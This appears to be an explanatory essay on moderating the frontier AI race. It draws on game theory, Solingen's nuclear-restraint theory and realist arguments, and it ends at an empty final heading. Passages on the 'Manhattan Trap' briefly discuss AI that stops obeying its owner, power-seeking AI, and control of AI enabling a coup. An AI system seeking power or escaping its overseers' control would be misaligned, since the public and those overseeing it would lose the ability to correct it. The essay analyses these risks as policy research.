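# Who could moderate a frontier AI arms race, and what domestic incentives would move them

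## The AI race, its participants and what moderating it would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A handful of companies compete to build these models, and the United States and China compete for the power they expect the models to bring. Officials and journalists call both contests "the AI race". Moderating the race means getting a participant to build, train or deploy frontier AI more slowly than it could, or under tighter limits.

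The argument for restraint starts from three dangers that Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) identify in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*: the rival may win, the race may lead to war, and people may lose control of superintelligence, meaning systems far more intelligent than themselves. Supporters of racing often concede part of this but reply that coming second would be worse. Arbel and Tokson (2026) report in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth takes this position on military AI, holding that moving too slowly is a greater risk than AI whose goals imperfectly match those of its users.

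Anyone who holds back in the race gives something up, so who could moderate it depends in good part on who would gain votes, office, money, staff or lower legal exposure at home in return. Such gains and losses are domestic incentives.

### Two races

The race between companies is largely American. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, estimates that there are around five serious competitors, perhaps only two and at most a dozen. Martin (2026), in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, treats Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as the top four. None has a secure lead. Arbel and Tokson observe that the order on the performance rankings changes month by month. The owners have a lot of money at stake. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although OpenAI's chief executive,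 Sam Altman, said that safety concerns would delay his company's sale. That month the heads of the leading companies also called for slower development.

Law does little to restrain these companies. Ferguson lists chips, electricity, engineers, capital and a growing public backlash as their constraints, and notes that US regulation is not among them. In an order of 2 June 2026, the president asked some developers to submit powerful new models for government review 30 days before release, but they can decline.

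The two states compete through these same companies and their Chinese counterparts. According to *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's computing capacity for AI, China 15 per cent and the European Union about 5. Private firms held 80 per cent of the world total in 2025, up from 40 per cent in 2019. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, though it has loosened the rules more than once. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu have committed 84 billion dollars to AI infrastructure by 2027. Freely downloadable models tend to follow the best American ones within months. Most other states are outside this contest and bargain over whose chips, cloud services and models they will depend on.

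Whether China is racing in the American sense is contested. The White House plan of July 2025 explicitly announced a race for "global dominance". Rendall and colleagues find no comparable public posture in Beijing, and they judge that secrecy and technology controls have not yet reached the level of the nuclear arms race. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, calls the US–China race largely a fiction that obscures a race among American companies. Some evidence suggests that China is racing. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence. Späth cites reports that China restricts foreign travel by people in advanced AI work, and that engineers in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory have reverse-engineered the Dutch machines needed to make the most advanced chips. This is good evidence that China does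 not want to rely on American technology, but much weaker evidence of a national drive to reach superintelligence first.

### Is it an arms race?

Most scholars who have studied whether AI development is an arms race say it is not, at least for AI as a whole. The defence analyst Paul Scharre explained why in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), using a definition that Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Wallace's definition requires abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states at once, driven by the pressure of the rivalry itself. Military budgets ordinarily grow by 4 or 5 per cent a year in real terms, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 per cent and may grow by as much as 25. One estimate for 2020 put American military research on AI at 5 billion dollars, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the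 share at roughly 1 per cent and spoke of an "adoption competition". Private investment is far larger, but most of it does not go into weapons. AI is also a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and nobody can count it the way they count warheads.

Wallace's definition leaves out growth that comes from domestic forces unrelated to the rivalry. If investors and competition between American firms account for most of the speed of AI development, the race between states is partly a by-product, and domestic measures could slow it without a treaty.

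The term "arms race" still fits in a narrower sense. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found broad agreement that AI competition could include an arms race in military uses, though many authors prefer "technology race" for the whole. Scharre himself allows for an arms race in speed, in which each military automates more of its decisions because the other has done so, until both have less control over a war and neither has an advantage. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that arms races are associated with war mainly where two states are already rivals, as the United States and China are.

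There is also a dispute over whether "race" is the right word. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI development has no finish line because knowledge leaks, rivals catch up, and a lead in AI resembles a lead in any other industry. Späth argues that for Washington and Beijing the contest is first-past-the-post, because the disadvantage of being second compounds over time. The disagreement depends largely on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors with less and less human work. If each generation speeds up the next without running into limits, a short lead could become permanent. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to prevent that. The question remains unsettled, but leaders may act on the fear of a permanent lead whether or not one is possible.

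The vocabulary is also used in domestic politics. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American officials and AI firms invoke China to argue against rules at home. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a 2025 hearing, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it rather than burden developers with European-style regulation. A politician who accepts that framing will find it hard to defend restraint, regardless of what Wallace's test would show.

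### Four kinds of restraint

Proposals to slow the race differ in what they would slow. A company can adopt any of them by itself, or a government can require it. (Export controls do not belong here: they slow a rival, and restraint begins with oneself.)

Slower training means that a company starts its next large model later, or builds it with less computing power, than it could. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls this kind of deliberate slowing "pacing". Frontier models still improve, and the hope is that safety work keeps up with them.

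Under delayed release, a company trains a model as usual but holds back the finished version, usually for testing. This is the mildest measure, since the company loses only some weeks or months of sales. It also affects the race least, because the company can keep using the unreleased model internally, including to develop the next one.

Limits on AI that builds AI would address that gap. They might cap the share of research that models do unaided, or require people to approve each step. Because these limits target acceleration, a firm could still sell its current products. Outsiders would struggle to check compliance, because the work happens inside the company's data centres.

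A halt stops development above some threshold, either for a set time or until certain conditions hold. An open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence alone, to last until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Martin describes a fatalism in the industry about such plans, a belief that if someone can invent the technology, someone will. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms may in the long run put superintelligence within reach of ordinary hardware, which would gradually weaken any halt.

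The domestic cost of these measures varies greatly. A month's delay before release costs one firm some revenue. A halt would hit an investment boom that may reach 2.5 per cent of American output in 2027, according to a projection Martin cites. An actor may therefore have good domestic reasons to support one kind of restraint but not another.

### Why rivals race when both would rather not

One explanation for why participants may keep racing even if they dislike the result is the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Suppose a state builds data centres, perhaps for its economy or its defences. Its rival cannot tell what they are for, assumes the worst and builds more of its own, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both may end up worse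 off. German interest in chemical weapons before the gas attacks of the First World War grew partly out of fear of French research, and the result was more suffering on both sides with no significant military gain for either.

AI aggravates the problem because progress is hard to see. Satellites can count missile silos, but advances in AI are in code, data and private computing clusters. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents conflicting views on the remedy. Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty is the main danger, so a faster, more open race might be safer than a slow, opaque one. Miles Brundage answers that speed makes companies cut corners. Arbel and Tokson add that talk of a race can itself set off escalation, since each side reads the other's preparations as hostile.

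The other idea is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both held back. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that the United States and China can get stuck in this dilemma.

Suppose each actor gets 4 if it races while its rival holds back, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. An actor also gets a domestic reward, *b*, whenever it holds back.

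| The rival | Racing | Holding back, no reward | Holding back, with reward | Holding back is better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds back | 4 | 3 | 3 + *b* | *b* > 1 |
| races | 2 | 0 | *b* | *b* > 2 |

Without the reward, racing scores higher in both rows (4 against 3, and 2 against 0), so both sides race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Once *b* exceeds 1 for both, mutual restraint becomes stable, because neither gains by breaking away. Mutual racing is still stable too, so the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. An actor whose *b* exceeds 2 does best by holding back, whatever its rival does.

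Between the two thresholds, the larger the reward *b*, the less an actor needs to trust its rival before holding back is the better choice. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 3*p* + *b* on average, and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Holding back is worth more when *p* exceeds 2 − *b*. An actor must therefore be more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will hold back if the reward is 1.2, but only a little over 20 per cent sure if it is 1.8.

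The two actors' rewards for holding back can differ. If one actor's reward exceeds 2 and the other's is between 1 and 2, the first holds back whatever the second does, and the second, knowing this, does best to hold back too. If the second actor's reward is below 1, it races ahead and gets the payoff of 4. One strongly motivated actor can therefore moderate the race, but only if its rival also has enough domestic reason to hold back.

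These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the payoffs. The thresholds are the two gaps in the table, 4 − 3 and 2 − 0. A penalty for racing has the same effect on the choice as an equal reward for restraint. The reward, *b*, can also be negative, as it is for a chief executive whose investors punish caution. AI shares fell in the week when company heads called for a slowdown.

Even the order of the payoffs is open to dispute. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both neglect safety earn more in a single round than two who both take care. Over the whole game, joint caution earns more only if the maximum accumulated risk exceeds about 13 per cent. Someone who thinks the danger is small will therefore see no dilemma and consider the race worthwhile.

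The same two thresholds can be derived from that danger. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They ask how bad the catastrophe must be before a state pauses, first if its rival pauses and then even if its rival races. They find mutual racing hardest to escape when the two states are nearly level. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the danger is already great enough that both sides should prefer joint restraint and lack only trust, which corresponds to a *b* between 1 and 2. These arguments depend on leaders believing in the danger. A domestic reward can work without that belief, since a president who thinks the warnings are exaggerated may still hold back if voters insist.

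Views differ on where such a reward might come from. Etel Solingen's work on nuclear weapons suggests that leaders would have reason to hold back if their supporters depend on exports and foreign investment, because an arms race that drove away trade and investment would lose them support at home. Those who see rivalry between states as the main driver doubt that any domestic reward can match the fear of a rival's lead. Others look to the companies, which are few enough to slow down together if each can be sure the rest will too. Some expect the pressure to come from voters and organised groups, including parents, churches and people living near data centres, who could make politicians lose elections for supporting the race.

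## The view that leaders hold back when their supporters depend on open markets

South Korea, Taiwan, Egypt, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil each kept the option of building nuclear weapons open for years, and each had renounced it by the early 1990s. Fear of other states, the usual explanation for why governments want the bomb, does not explain these reversals well. In *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, Solingen (1994) pointed out that the security worries of such states stayed more or less constant for thirty years while the nuclear policies of several of them changed. Throughout the Cold War, two superpowers dominated, both pressed smaller states to stay non-nuclear, and international norms opposed the spread of the weapons. These constant conditions cannot explain why a country changed course when it did.

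Fear of attack is also a poor predictor of which countries pursue nuclear weapons capabilities. Argentina and Brazil lived in a much safer region than the states of the Middle East, yet they worked on such capabilities for more than two decades. Analysts have named Israel, Taiwan, South Korea and sometimes South Africa as the states most vulnerable to a massive conventional attack, and three of those four gave up the nuclear option. Fear also doesn't determine how a leader will respond. Solingen notes in *Author's Response*, a reply to reviewers, that balance-of-power arguments could justify Japan in the 1960s either building nuclear weapons or not, and either relying on American protection or not.

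Solingen's own explanation, the political-survival account, links leaders' nuclear choices to how they gain and keep power at home. Leaders who depend on growth through the world economy have reasons to avoid nuclear weapons, while leaders who depend on self-sufficiency and nationalism have reasons to want them. *Nuclear Logics* (2007) applies this idea to nine cases in East Asia and the Middle East. Solingen accepts that the balance of power matters more than domestic survival in some cases, but argues that scholars who leave out domestic survival overstate how much threats and alliances explain.

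She studies fence-sitters, second-tier states that could seek nuclear weapons but have not committed either way. She wants to explain effective commitments to do without such weapons, which require more than signing a treaty. Iraq ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and ran a nuclear weapons programme anyway.

### From trade ties to nuclear policy

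How people earn their living shapes what they want from their government. Exporters need foreign customers and large private banks need foreign credit, whereas factories whose products cost more than imports need tariffs and subsidies. Most of these groups would ordinarily pay little attention to nuclear policy. That changed in the 1970s, when the United States, soon joined by other suppliers of nuclear technology, began to penalise countries that kept their nuclear intentions ambiguous, for instance by refusing to open all their facilities to international inspection. These countries could lose access to markets, capital and technology, so a firm that imported advanced computers had a stake in whether its government accepted inspectors.

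Solingen, in *Mapping Internationalization* (2001), imagines an Indian businesswoman whose partner is an American firm. India's 1998 nuclear test may stir her national pride, and she may have mild doubts about the treaties it defied. But as the costs to her business rise, she has more reason to lobby the government or help replace it. A minister who once opposed the bomb as a pacifist may come to support it because Hindu nationalists are now his main supporters.

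Politicians then have to build a coalition out of such people, usually by trading favours. Each partner gets what it cares about most and gives way on the rest. Suppose one group strongly opposes foreign trade but mildly favours arms control, while another strongly opposes arms control but mildly favours trade. If each gives up its milder preference, they can form a coalition that opposes both. This helps explain why the two positions so often go together, although neither implies the other. Partners also bring different kinds of power: soldiers have force, industrialists can invest or leave, and unions can strike.

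Two ideal types emerge from this bargaining. No real government matches either one exactly.

| | Internationalizing coalition | Inward-looking coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Exporters and their suppliers; large banks and industrial groups that can survive without protection; competitive farm exporters | Firms that compete with imports; state enterprises and banks; small businesses tied to the home market |
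| Workers and professionals | Skilled workers in exporting firms; managers, scientists and other professionals with international ties | Unskilled workers and those in uncompetitive industries; state employees; underemployed intellectuals |
| Parts of the state | Central bank, finance ministry, managers of export zones | Agencies that issue import licences or control capital; internal security services |
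| Armed forces | Join if openness does not threaten their budgets or standing | Often join, together with the arms industry |
| Others | Consumers of imported goods | Nationalist, ethnic and militant religious movements; politicians who rely on state enterprises for patronage |

A weapons programme endangers the growth that keeps an internationalizing coalition together. Investors and lenders may stay away, and foreign governments may close their markets or cut off aid. Suppliers may refuse advanced technology, including the reactors an oil-importing country wants for electricity. The country also loses its reputation for being predictable, which lenders value. Restraint can bring debt relief, export markets and aid, which the coalition's leader can use to reward supporters and win new ones.

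An inward-looking leader loses much less, because few of the coalition's members depend on foreign money or customers. Broad sanctions can even rally the country behind the government. Nuclear programmes also help such leaders at home. In lecture slides, Solingen calls them allies of inward-looking coalitions, since they support a large technical and industrial bureaucracy, escape normal budget oversight and feed nationalist myths. A programme can feed these myths without producing a working bomb.

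The leader then chooses the policy that serves the coalition keeping them in power, whether or not it serves the country. At least in the short term, the gains from trade need to reach only that coalition, not the whole population.

The strength of the coalition affects how far and how fast policy moves. Solingen finds that nuclear policy shifted quickly in South Korea and Taiwan, where export interests were concentrated and faced little opposition. Weaker reformers hesitate because their opponents can accuse them of selling out to foreigners. Many governments have supporters of both kinds. Solingen calls these governments hybrids and expects them to drift between openness and confrontation.

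### Why reformers may want to close a programme anyway

Solingen argues that internationalizing coalitions also have a purely domestic reason for restraint, separate from any payment foreigners offer for compliance. They see little value in an ambiguous nuclear programme because, in fence-sitting states, it typically belongs to the oversized public sector they want to cut. Such programmes enlarge the state, add to inflation and sustain businesses that depend on public money. She cites an estimate that a weapons programme would have needed three-quarters of all the spending in India's proposed fourth five-year plan.

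Giving up the programme therefore weakens the reformers' opponents. Ending ambiguity opens the nuclear budget to scrutiny, and an agency that has to justify its spending tends to shrink. Its officials and state contractors lose money and influence, while finance ministries, central banks and private firms gain. A reforming president might want that result even if no foreign government offered anything in return.

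A government's motive affects how long its restraint lasts. One that gave up its nuclear option only in exchange for payments may take it back when the payments stop. If it has also broken up the agencies and firms behind the programme, fewer people remain to lobby for a restart. The two motives are hard to tell apart, since the same coalition usually has both.

### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil changed economic course many times between 1950 and 1990, so their histories can be used to check whether nuclear policy changed too. In Solingen's account, both nuclear programmes began under nationalist leaders in the early 1950s. Juan Perón's coalition in Argentina consisted of small and medium-sized firms producing for the home market, state companies and the main trade union organisation. Perón rejected foreign borrowing and membership of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Relying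 on a false claim by the Austrian physicist who ran the programme, he also announced that Argentina had mastered nuclear fusion. In Brazil, Getúlio Vargas restricted foreign investment and demanded nuclear know-how and equipment in return for any uranium or thorium sold to the United States. The admiral in charge of Brazilian research tried to buy three centrifuge systems from West Germany to enrich uranium.

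Brazil's nuclear policy then changed with its presidents. Café Filho, who took over in 1954 and courted foreign investors, dismissed the admiral and let the United States control uranium research and extraction for two years. Juscelino Kubitschek, who came to power with help from the old Vargas coalition, set up a parliamentary inquiry after allegations of improper American influence on his predecessor. The inquiry recommended an independent nuclear capability. Jânio Quadros and João Goulart, nationalist presidents of the early 1960s, kept to that course.

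Argentina's record is less clear. After a coup removed Perón in 1955, the armed services divided the state's industrial assets among themselves, and the navy protected the nuclear programme through several unstable governments. Attempts to open the economy coincided with attempts to curb the programme, but neither achieved much. The most serious attempt came after 1976, when the economy minister, José Martínez de Hoz, tried to shrink the state sector. The navy defended its programme, and the minister lost his post.

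The military governments that ruled Argentina and Brazil for much of the 1960s and 1970s kept a good deal of protection for industry but also borrowed abroad, sought foreign investment and promoted industrial exports. Their nuclear policy was just as mixed. They rejected the NPT and would not bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, into effect on their territory. But they neither built a weapon nor threatened to build one, and in 1980 the two military presidents signed agreements on nuclear cooperation. The elected governments of the mid-1980s moved slowly on both economic reform and nuclear cooperation, while parts of Brazil's military continued a "parallel program" with weapons applications.

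Nuclear policy changed under Carlos Menem in Argentina and Fernando Collor de Mello in Brazil, who both committed themselves to drastic market reform at the end of the decade. In November 1990 the two countries explicitly renounced nuclear weapons for the first time, and in December 1991 they approved a system of mutual inspections. Collor closed presumed test sites. In Argentina, control of the nuclear programme passed from the navy, which had held it for more than 35 years, to Menem's director of planning, whose main goal was to privatise it. The agreement reassured investors and the reforms cut back a costly state enterprise, so both of Solingen's channels operated. After Collor resigned in 1992, his successor, Itamar Franco, attacked international lenders and endorsed statements about Brazil's nuclear sovereignty. The foreign and economic ministries nevertheless pressed the lower house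 into approving the inspection agreement in late 1993.

The timing supports the theory, most clearly in Brazil in the 1950s, when nuclear policy reversed twice within a few years as economic policy did. Argentina is harder to explain, because Martínez de Hoz wanted much the same cuts as Menem but failed to get them. The theory therefore has to account for a coalition's strength as well as its aims. Without a separate measure of that strength, any reforming government that kept its nuclear programme could be called weak. Around 1990, both countries had also recently returned to elected government and the Cold War was ending, so this case alone cannot separate the effects of those changes from the effect of economic reform.

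### Why the neighbours' coalitions matter

A leader who wants to renounce nuclear weapons must persuade people at home that the country will still be safe, which is easier when a neighboring government also wants to renounce them. Solingen finds that internationalizing coalitions start fewer international crises, restrain their arms industries and seek regional cooperation, all of which protects their economic plans. Inward-looking coalitions build up their armed forces and play up national, ethnic or religious differences within the region.

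Each kind of coalition therefore helps its counterparts across the border. A hostile neighbour gives nationalist politicians the enemy they need and makes it easier to accuse reformers of weakness. Solingen notes that Israel's Labor party was relatively open to a nuclear-weapon-free zone but could not risk disarming alone while Arab governments refused to recognise the country. She expected a comprehensive peace settlement to have the opposite effect, because militants on both sides would lose much of what they campaign on.

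Argentina and Brazil reached their agreement when reformers governed both countries. India and Pakistan came close to this position in 1991. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, who favoured free markets and foreign investment, proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone. India also had a reforming government, but it was in a minority and faced a rising nationalist opposition, and it neither accepted nor completely rejected the offer. In the game described earlier, mutual restraint is stable only if both sides' leaders gain enough at home from holding back. On Solingen's account, those gains are linked, because each government's behaviour changes how much its rival's leaders can gain at home from restraint.

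Solingen's account requires each neighbour to depend on the world economy, but the neighbours need not trade much with each other. This separates it from the older idea that trade between two countries keeps the peace between them. If neighbouring coalitions reinforce each other, nuclear policies should also cluster by region, and Solingen finds that they do. Since the late 1960s the norm in East Asia has been to renounce nuclear weapons, with North Korea as the exception. In the Middle East she finds the reverse pattern, with Egypt as the exception.

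### Why democracy alone does not explain restraint

Democracies rarely fight one another, and in the early 1990s many people expected the spread of democracy to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Nobody had worked out that argument systematically, so Solingen did so before criticising it. Voters bear the costs of war and can remove leaders who risk it. Open debate makes cheating on an agreement harder to hide, and a stable democracy binds the next government to what the last one signed. Two democracies should therefore trust each other enough to disarm, while a democracy facing a dictatorship would be more likely to want a deterrent.

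The record does not show that democracies cooperate more readily than dictatorships. Democratic governments in India and Pakistan failed to agree on mutual disarmament, while the generals who ruled Argentina and Brazil began to cooperate. Both democracies and dictatorships signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco and joined the NPT. Solingen also doubts the reasoning, because scholars usually assume that dictatorships are less reliable partners and seldom test it, and because most of the evidence that democracies keep the peace comes from rich, stable countries unlike most fence-sitters. Elections can also strengthen parties that want nuclear weapons. India's Bharatiya Janata Party, then the main opposition, called for bans on foreign loans, investment and imports, and for India to build and deploy nuclear weapons.

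Solingen concludes that political freedom is neither necessary nor sufficient for nuclear cooperation. Her counterexamples defeat the claim that democracy by itself produces restraint, but democracy may still play a smaller part. In Argentina and Brazil, elected presidents completed the nuclear cooperation that the generals had begun. Solingen also thinks that economic opening probably needs democracy to last, and she suggests that opening may lead to both democracy and nuclear restraint.

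### What would count against the theory

The theory expects internationalizing coalitions to abstain from nuclear weapons and inward-looking ones to keep the nuclear option. This is a tendency, so a single exception would not refute it. It would count against the theory if internationalizing coalitions that were secure in power repeatedly built nuclear weapons despite the economic cost, or if inward-looking coalitions repeatedly gave them up and accepted inspections without being forced to. In her reply to reviewers, Solingen says that *Nuclear Logics* sets out four scenarios, two that would support her argument and two that would not. In 1994 she looked at the states beyond the original five nuclear powers that had considered a nuclear option in the previous three decades, and found that none had endorsed a nuclear-weapon-free zone under a nationalist coalition.

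A new nuclear state would not necessarily count against her theory. If protectionists replace an internationalizing government and then build a bomb, her prediction holds. A global recession could lead to the same result by ruining leaders who had staked their position on open markets. She also mentions that internationalizing leaders could overplay nationalist themes, miscalculate and end up with a weapons programme, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. If her supporters could explain away every contrary case as a miscalculation, the theory would rule out very little.

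A fair test must therefore classify a coalition by its economic policies and supporters before looking at what it did about nuclear weapons. Solingen asks the same of scholars who explain nuclear policy by threats, because they often judge a state's insecurity to have been acute only after it has tested a bomb. In the 2001 article she sorted 98 coalitions in 19 states into types and compared their behaviour. The order of events also matters, because if governments usually renounced nuclear weapons before they gained access to world markets, trade could not have created the political support for renouncing them.

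The foreign channel also depends on other governments and investors being willing to penalize a country for building the weapons. Solingen acknowledged in 1994 that a country could join the world economy while resisting international rules on security or human rights, and gave China as an example. She thought tolerance for this might be declining fast. If a government can build the weapons and still keep its investors, customers and suppliers, an internationalizing leader has much less reason to hold back, because only the domestic motive for cutting the programme remains.

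## The view that rivalry between states overrides domestic incentives

Realists doubt that lost trade or investment would hold back a leader who feared for the country's survival. Their school of international relations starts from the absence of any authority above states. Nobody will rescue a state that falls behind or punish a rival that breaks its word, so each state has to judge others by what they could do to it. The worst outcome is to be at an adversary's mercy, and no gain in exports or votes makes up for that. Once the stakes are high enough, the loss from holding back alone in the payoff table would outweigh any domestic reward, so a leader backed by exporters should behave like one backed by generals.

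A realist can accept much of Solingen's nuclear evidence and still expect a race in AI, because a lead in AI might be decisive in a way that a small nuclear arsenal never was.

### Could a lead in AI be decisive?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to get one's way by every means of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, argued that a lead of only months could be enough, because AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in that time. He also expected the advantage to hold against nuclear weapons. The claim depends on this, because a state with a second-strike capability, meaning it can still destroy its attacker's cities after being hit, is very hard to conquer.

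Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, describes how a country might lose its nuclear deterrent. An attacker would have to destroy silos, mobile launchers and submarines within minutes and intercept whatever survived. Radar and laser satellites could spot the submarines and launchers, underwater drones could follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors could be stationed in orbit. The main obstacle so far has been cost. If a missile costs 1 million dollars and the interceptor that stops it costs 10 million, one side can add missiles more cheaply than the other can stop them. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s by doing most of the engineering and paperwork. In his example, interceptors fall to 100,000 dollars while the rival's missiles still cost 1 million.

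That example needs a hundredfold cut, since a tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. Even a tenfold cut looks demanding on Pimpale's own figures. At the two launch companies whose accounts he examines, research and administration make up between half and two-thirds of spending, so eliminating both would cut costs by a factor of two or three. The rest would have to come from cheaper components and production.

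The political scientist James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI could make a disarming strike safe for the attacker. It would be a single, enormously complicated operation that nobody could test in advance, and the target would be working to spoil it. A threatened state could cut its command systems off from outside networks, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities the way traffickers smuggle drugs. 80,000 Hours's *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026) also argues that deterrence will probably survive. Because a defender needs only a few surviving warheads to retaliate, an attacker would have to be nearly certain of success, so the sceptics have the stronger argument for now. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Kreps volume, points out that fear of a disarming strike could start a race, or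 a war, even if the strike is impossible.

### What realists expect

American politicians argued for racing in September 2026, after the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China", although AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* reports that he also wanted some guardrails.

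The defence analysts Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that going as quickly as possible is "the only plausible way" to stay ahead in AI weapons. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat while American law holds the United States to it, citing German breaches of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet breaches of arms treaties. They also consider inspection almost impossible. They would instead deny China chips, tools and expertise without seeking its consent. Dario Amodei accepts part of this logic. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he thinks companies in democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

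If realists are right, restraint has to come from outside domestic politics, and a new government with different supporters should make no difference. A leading state may slow down because it fears that a rival will attack its data centres. Two states may both relax because each could still destroy the other, and so could survive coming second. Or they may reach an agreement that they can enforce. Amodei thinks a deal would need strong verification, or terms so narrow that cheating would bring no existential military advantage. A clear leader may not want a deal because, as Pimpale notes, only the laggard would gain from it.

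American policy only partly fits this view. A government convinced that second place meant subjugation would hardly let its rival buy advanced chips, yet Washington has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently raced. Technology companies also cite competition with China when they lobby, so hearing politicians cite it is weak evidence that fear of China motivates those politicians.

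Mutual vulnerability may also restrain states less in AI than it did in the Cold War. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a nuclear case in which a state considering a first strike has a probability *π* of disarming its rival and winning a prize *V*. The state loses *I* by attacking, whatever the outcome, and a further *D* to retaliation if the strike fails. Striking beats waiting only if *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* is above zero, so *V* must exceed [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*. With *I* at 1 and *D* at 100, the prize must exceed 102 if the chance of success is one in two, and 910 if it is one in ten. More destructive retaliation makes waiting more attractive.

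Waiting does not offer the same safety when the race is for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental tasks. A state that waits will be dominated if its rival succeeds, and ruined along with the rival if the rival loses control of its system. Because catastrophe is possible whether a state races or waits, the prospect of a larger catastrophe no longer gives it a clear reason to wait. However, a laggard could still attack before the leader's system is ready, and the case against racing starts from that possibility.

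### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue from realist premises that racing is self-defeating. The title alludes to proposals for an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. They grant that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. On those assumptions, a state that races has to avoid or survive a rival's attack, then keep control of its system, and then preserve its own form of government.

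A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to strike before the leader finishes its AI system. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. A rival that did not understand the threat would hold off, but it would not be racing either, so the leader would have no need to race. A rival might also hold off because it did not know how far the project had got, but data centres of that size are hard to hide. If it held off because it thought it could still win, the race would be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. Tight security gives a rival more reason to attack, because it cannot keep up by stealing the technology.

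Researchers disagree about how likely such an attack is. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict. Rendall and colleagues give reasons for doubt: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage may not work, and it is hard to imagine bombing a nuclear-armed country over seemingly harmless computing. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think visible runaway progress in a rival's AI could change minds. Chinese models are only months behind, so Beijing has reason to think it can catch up. That lowers the risk of attack but leaves American developers little room to slow down for safety. War could also start without an attempt to stop a project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that autonomous weapons could knock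 out command centres and that AI-based intelligence could reveal where warheads are.

The argument about control starts from the racers' own assumption that AI could defeat the strongest armies. Such a system would threaten its owner just as much if it stopped obeying. A decisive lead also requires very fast progress, because rivals would match or interrupt anything slower. That speed leaves little time to work out how to control the system, which makes losing control more likely, though nobody knows by how much. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

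Aschenbrenner drew the opposite lesson, that a healthy lead would give the United States time to spend on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this would work only if China did not attack first and Washington wanted to use its lead for safety. They suggest sharing safety research, since no state wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

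If the winner does keep control, the company, agency or president running the system would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. Racing adds haste and secrecy, so legislators and courts have less chance to set limits. Fearon similarly argues that if AI really gave its owners godlike powers, no safeguard would be secure enough to trust even one's own government with them.

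This part of the argument goes beyond realism, which assumes that states seek to survive, whether or not they stay democracies. The official who would hold the power might welcome the loss of democracy, but legislators, judges and opposition parties would be worse off. They therefore have a domestic reason to resist a race that their country's leader might favour.

### How much trust would holding back require?

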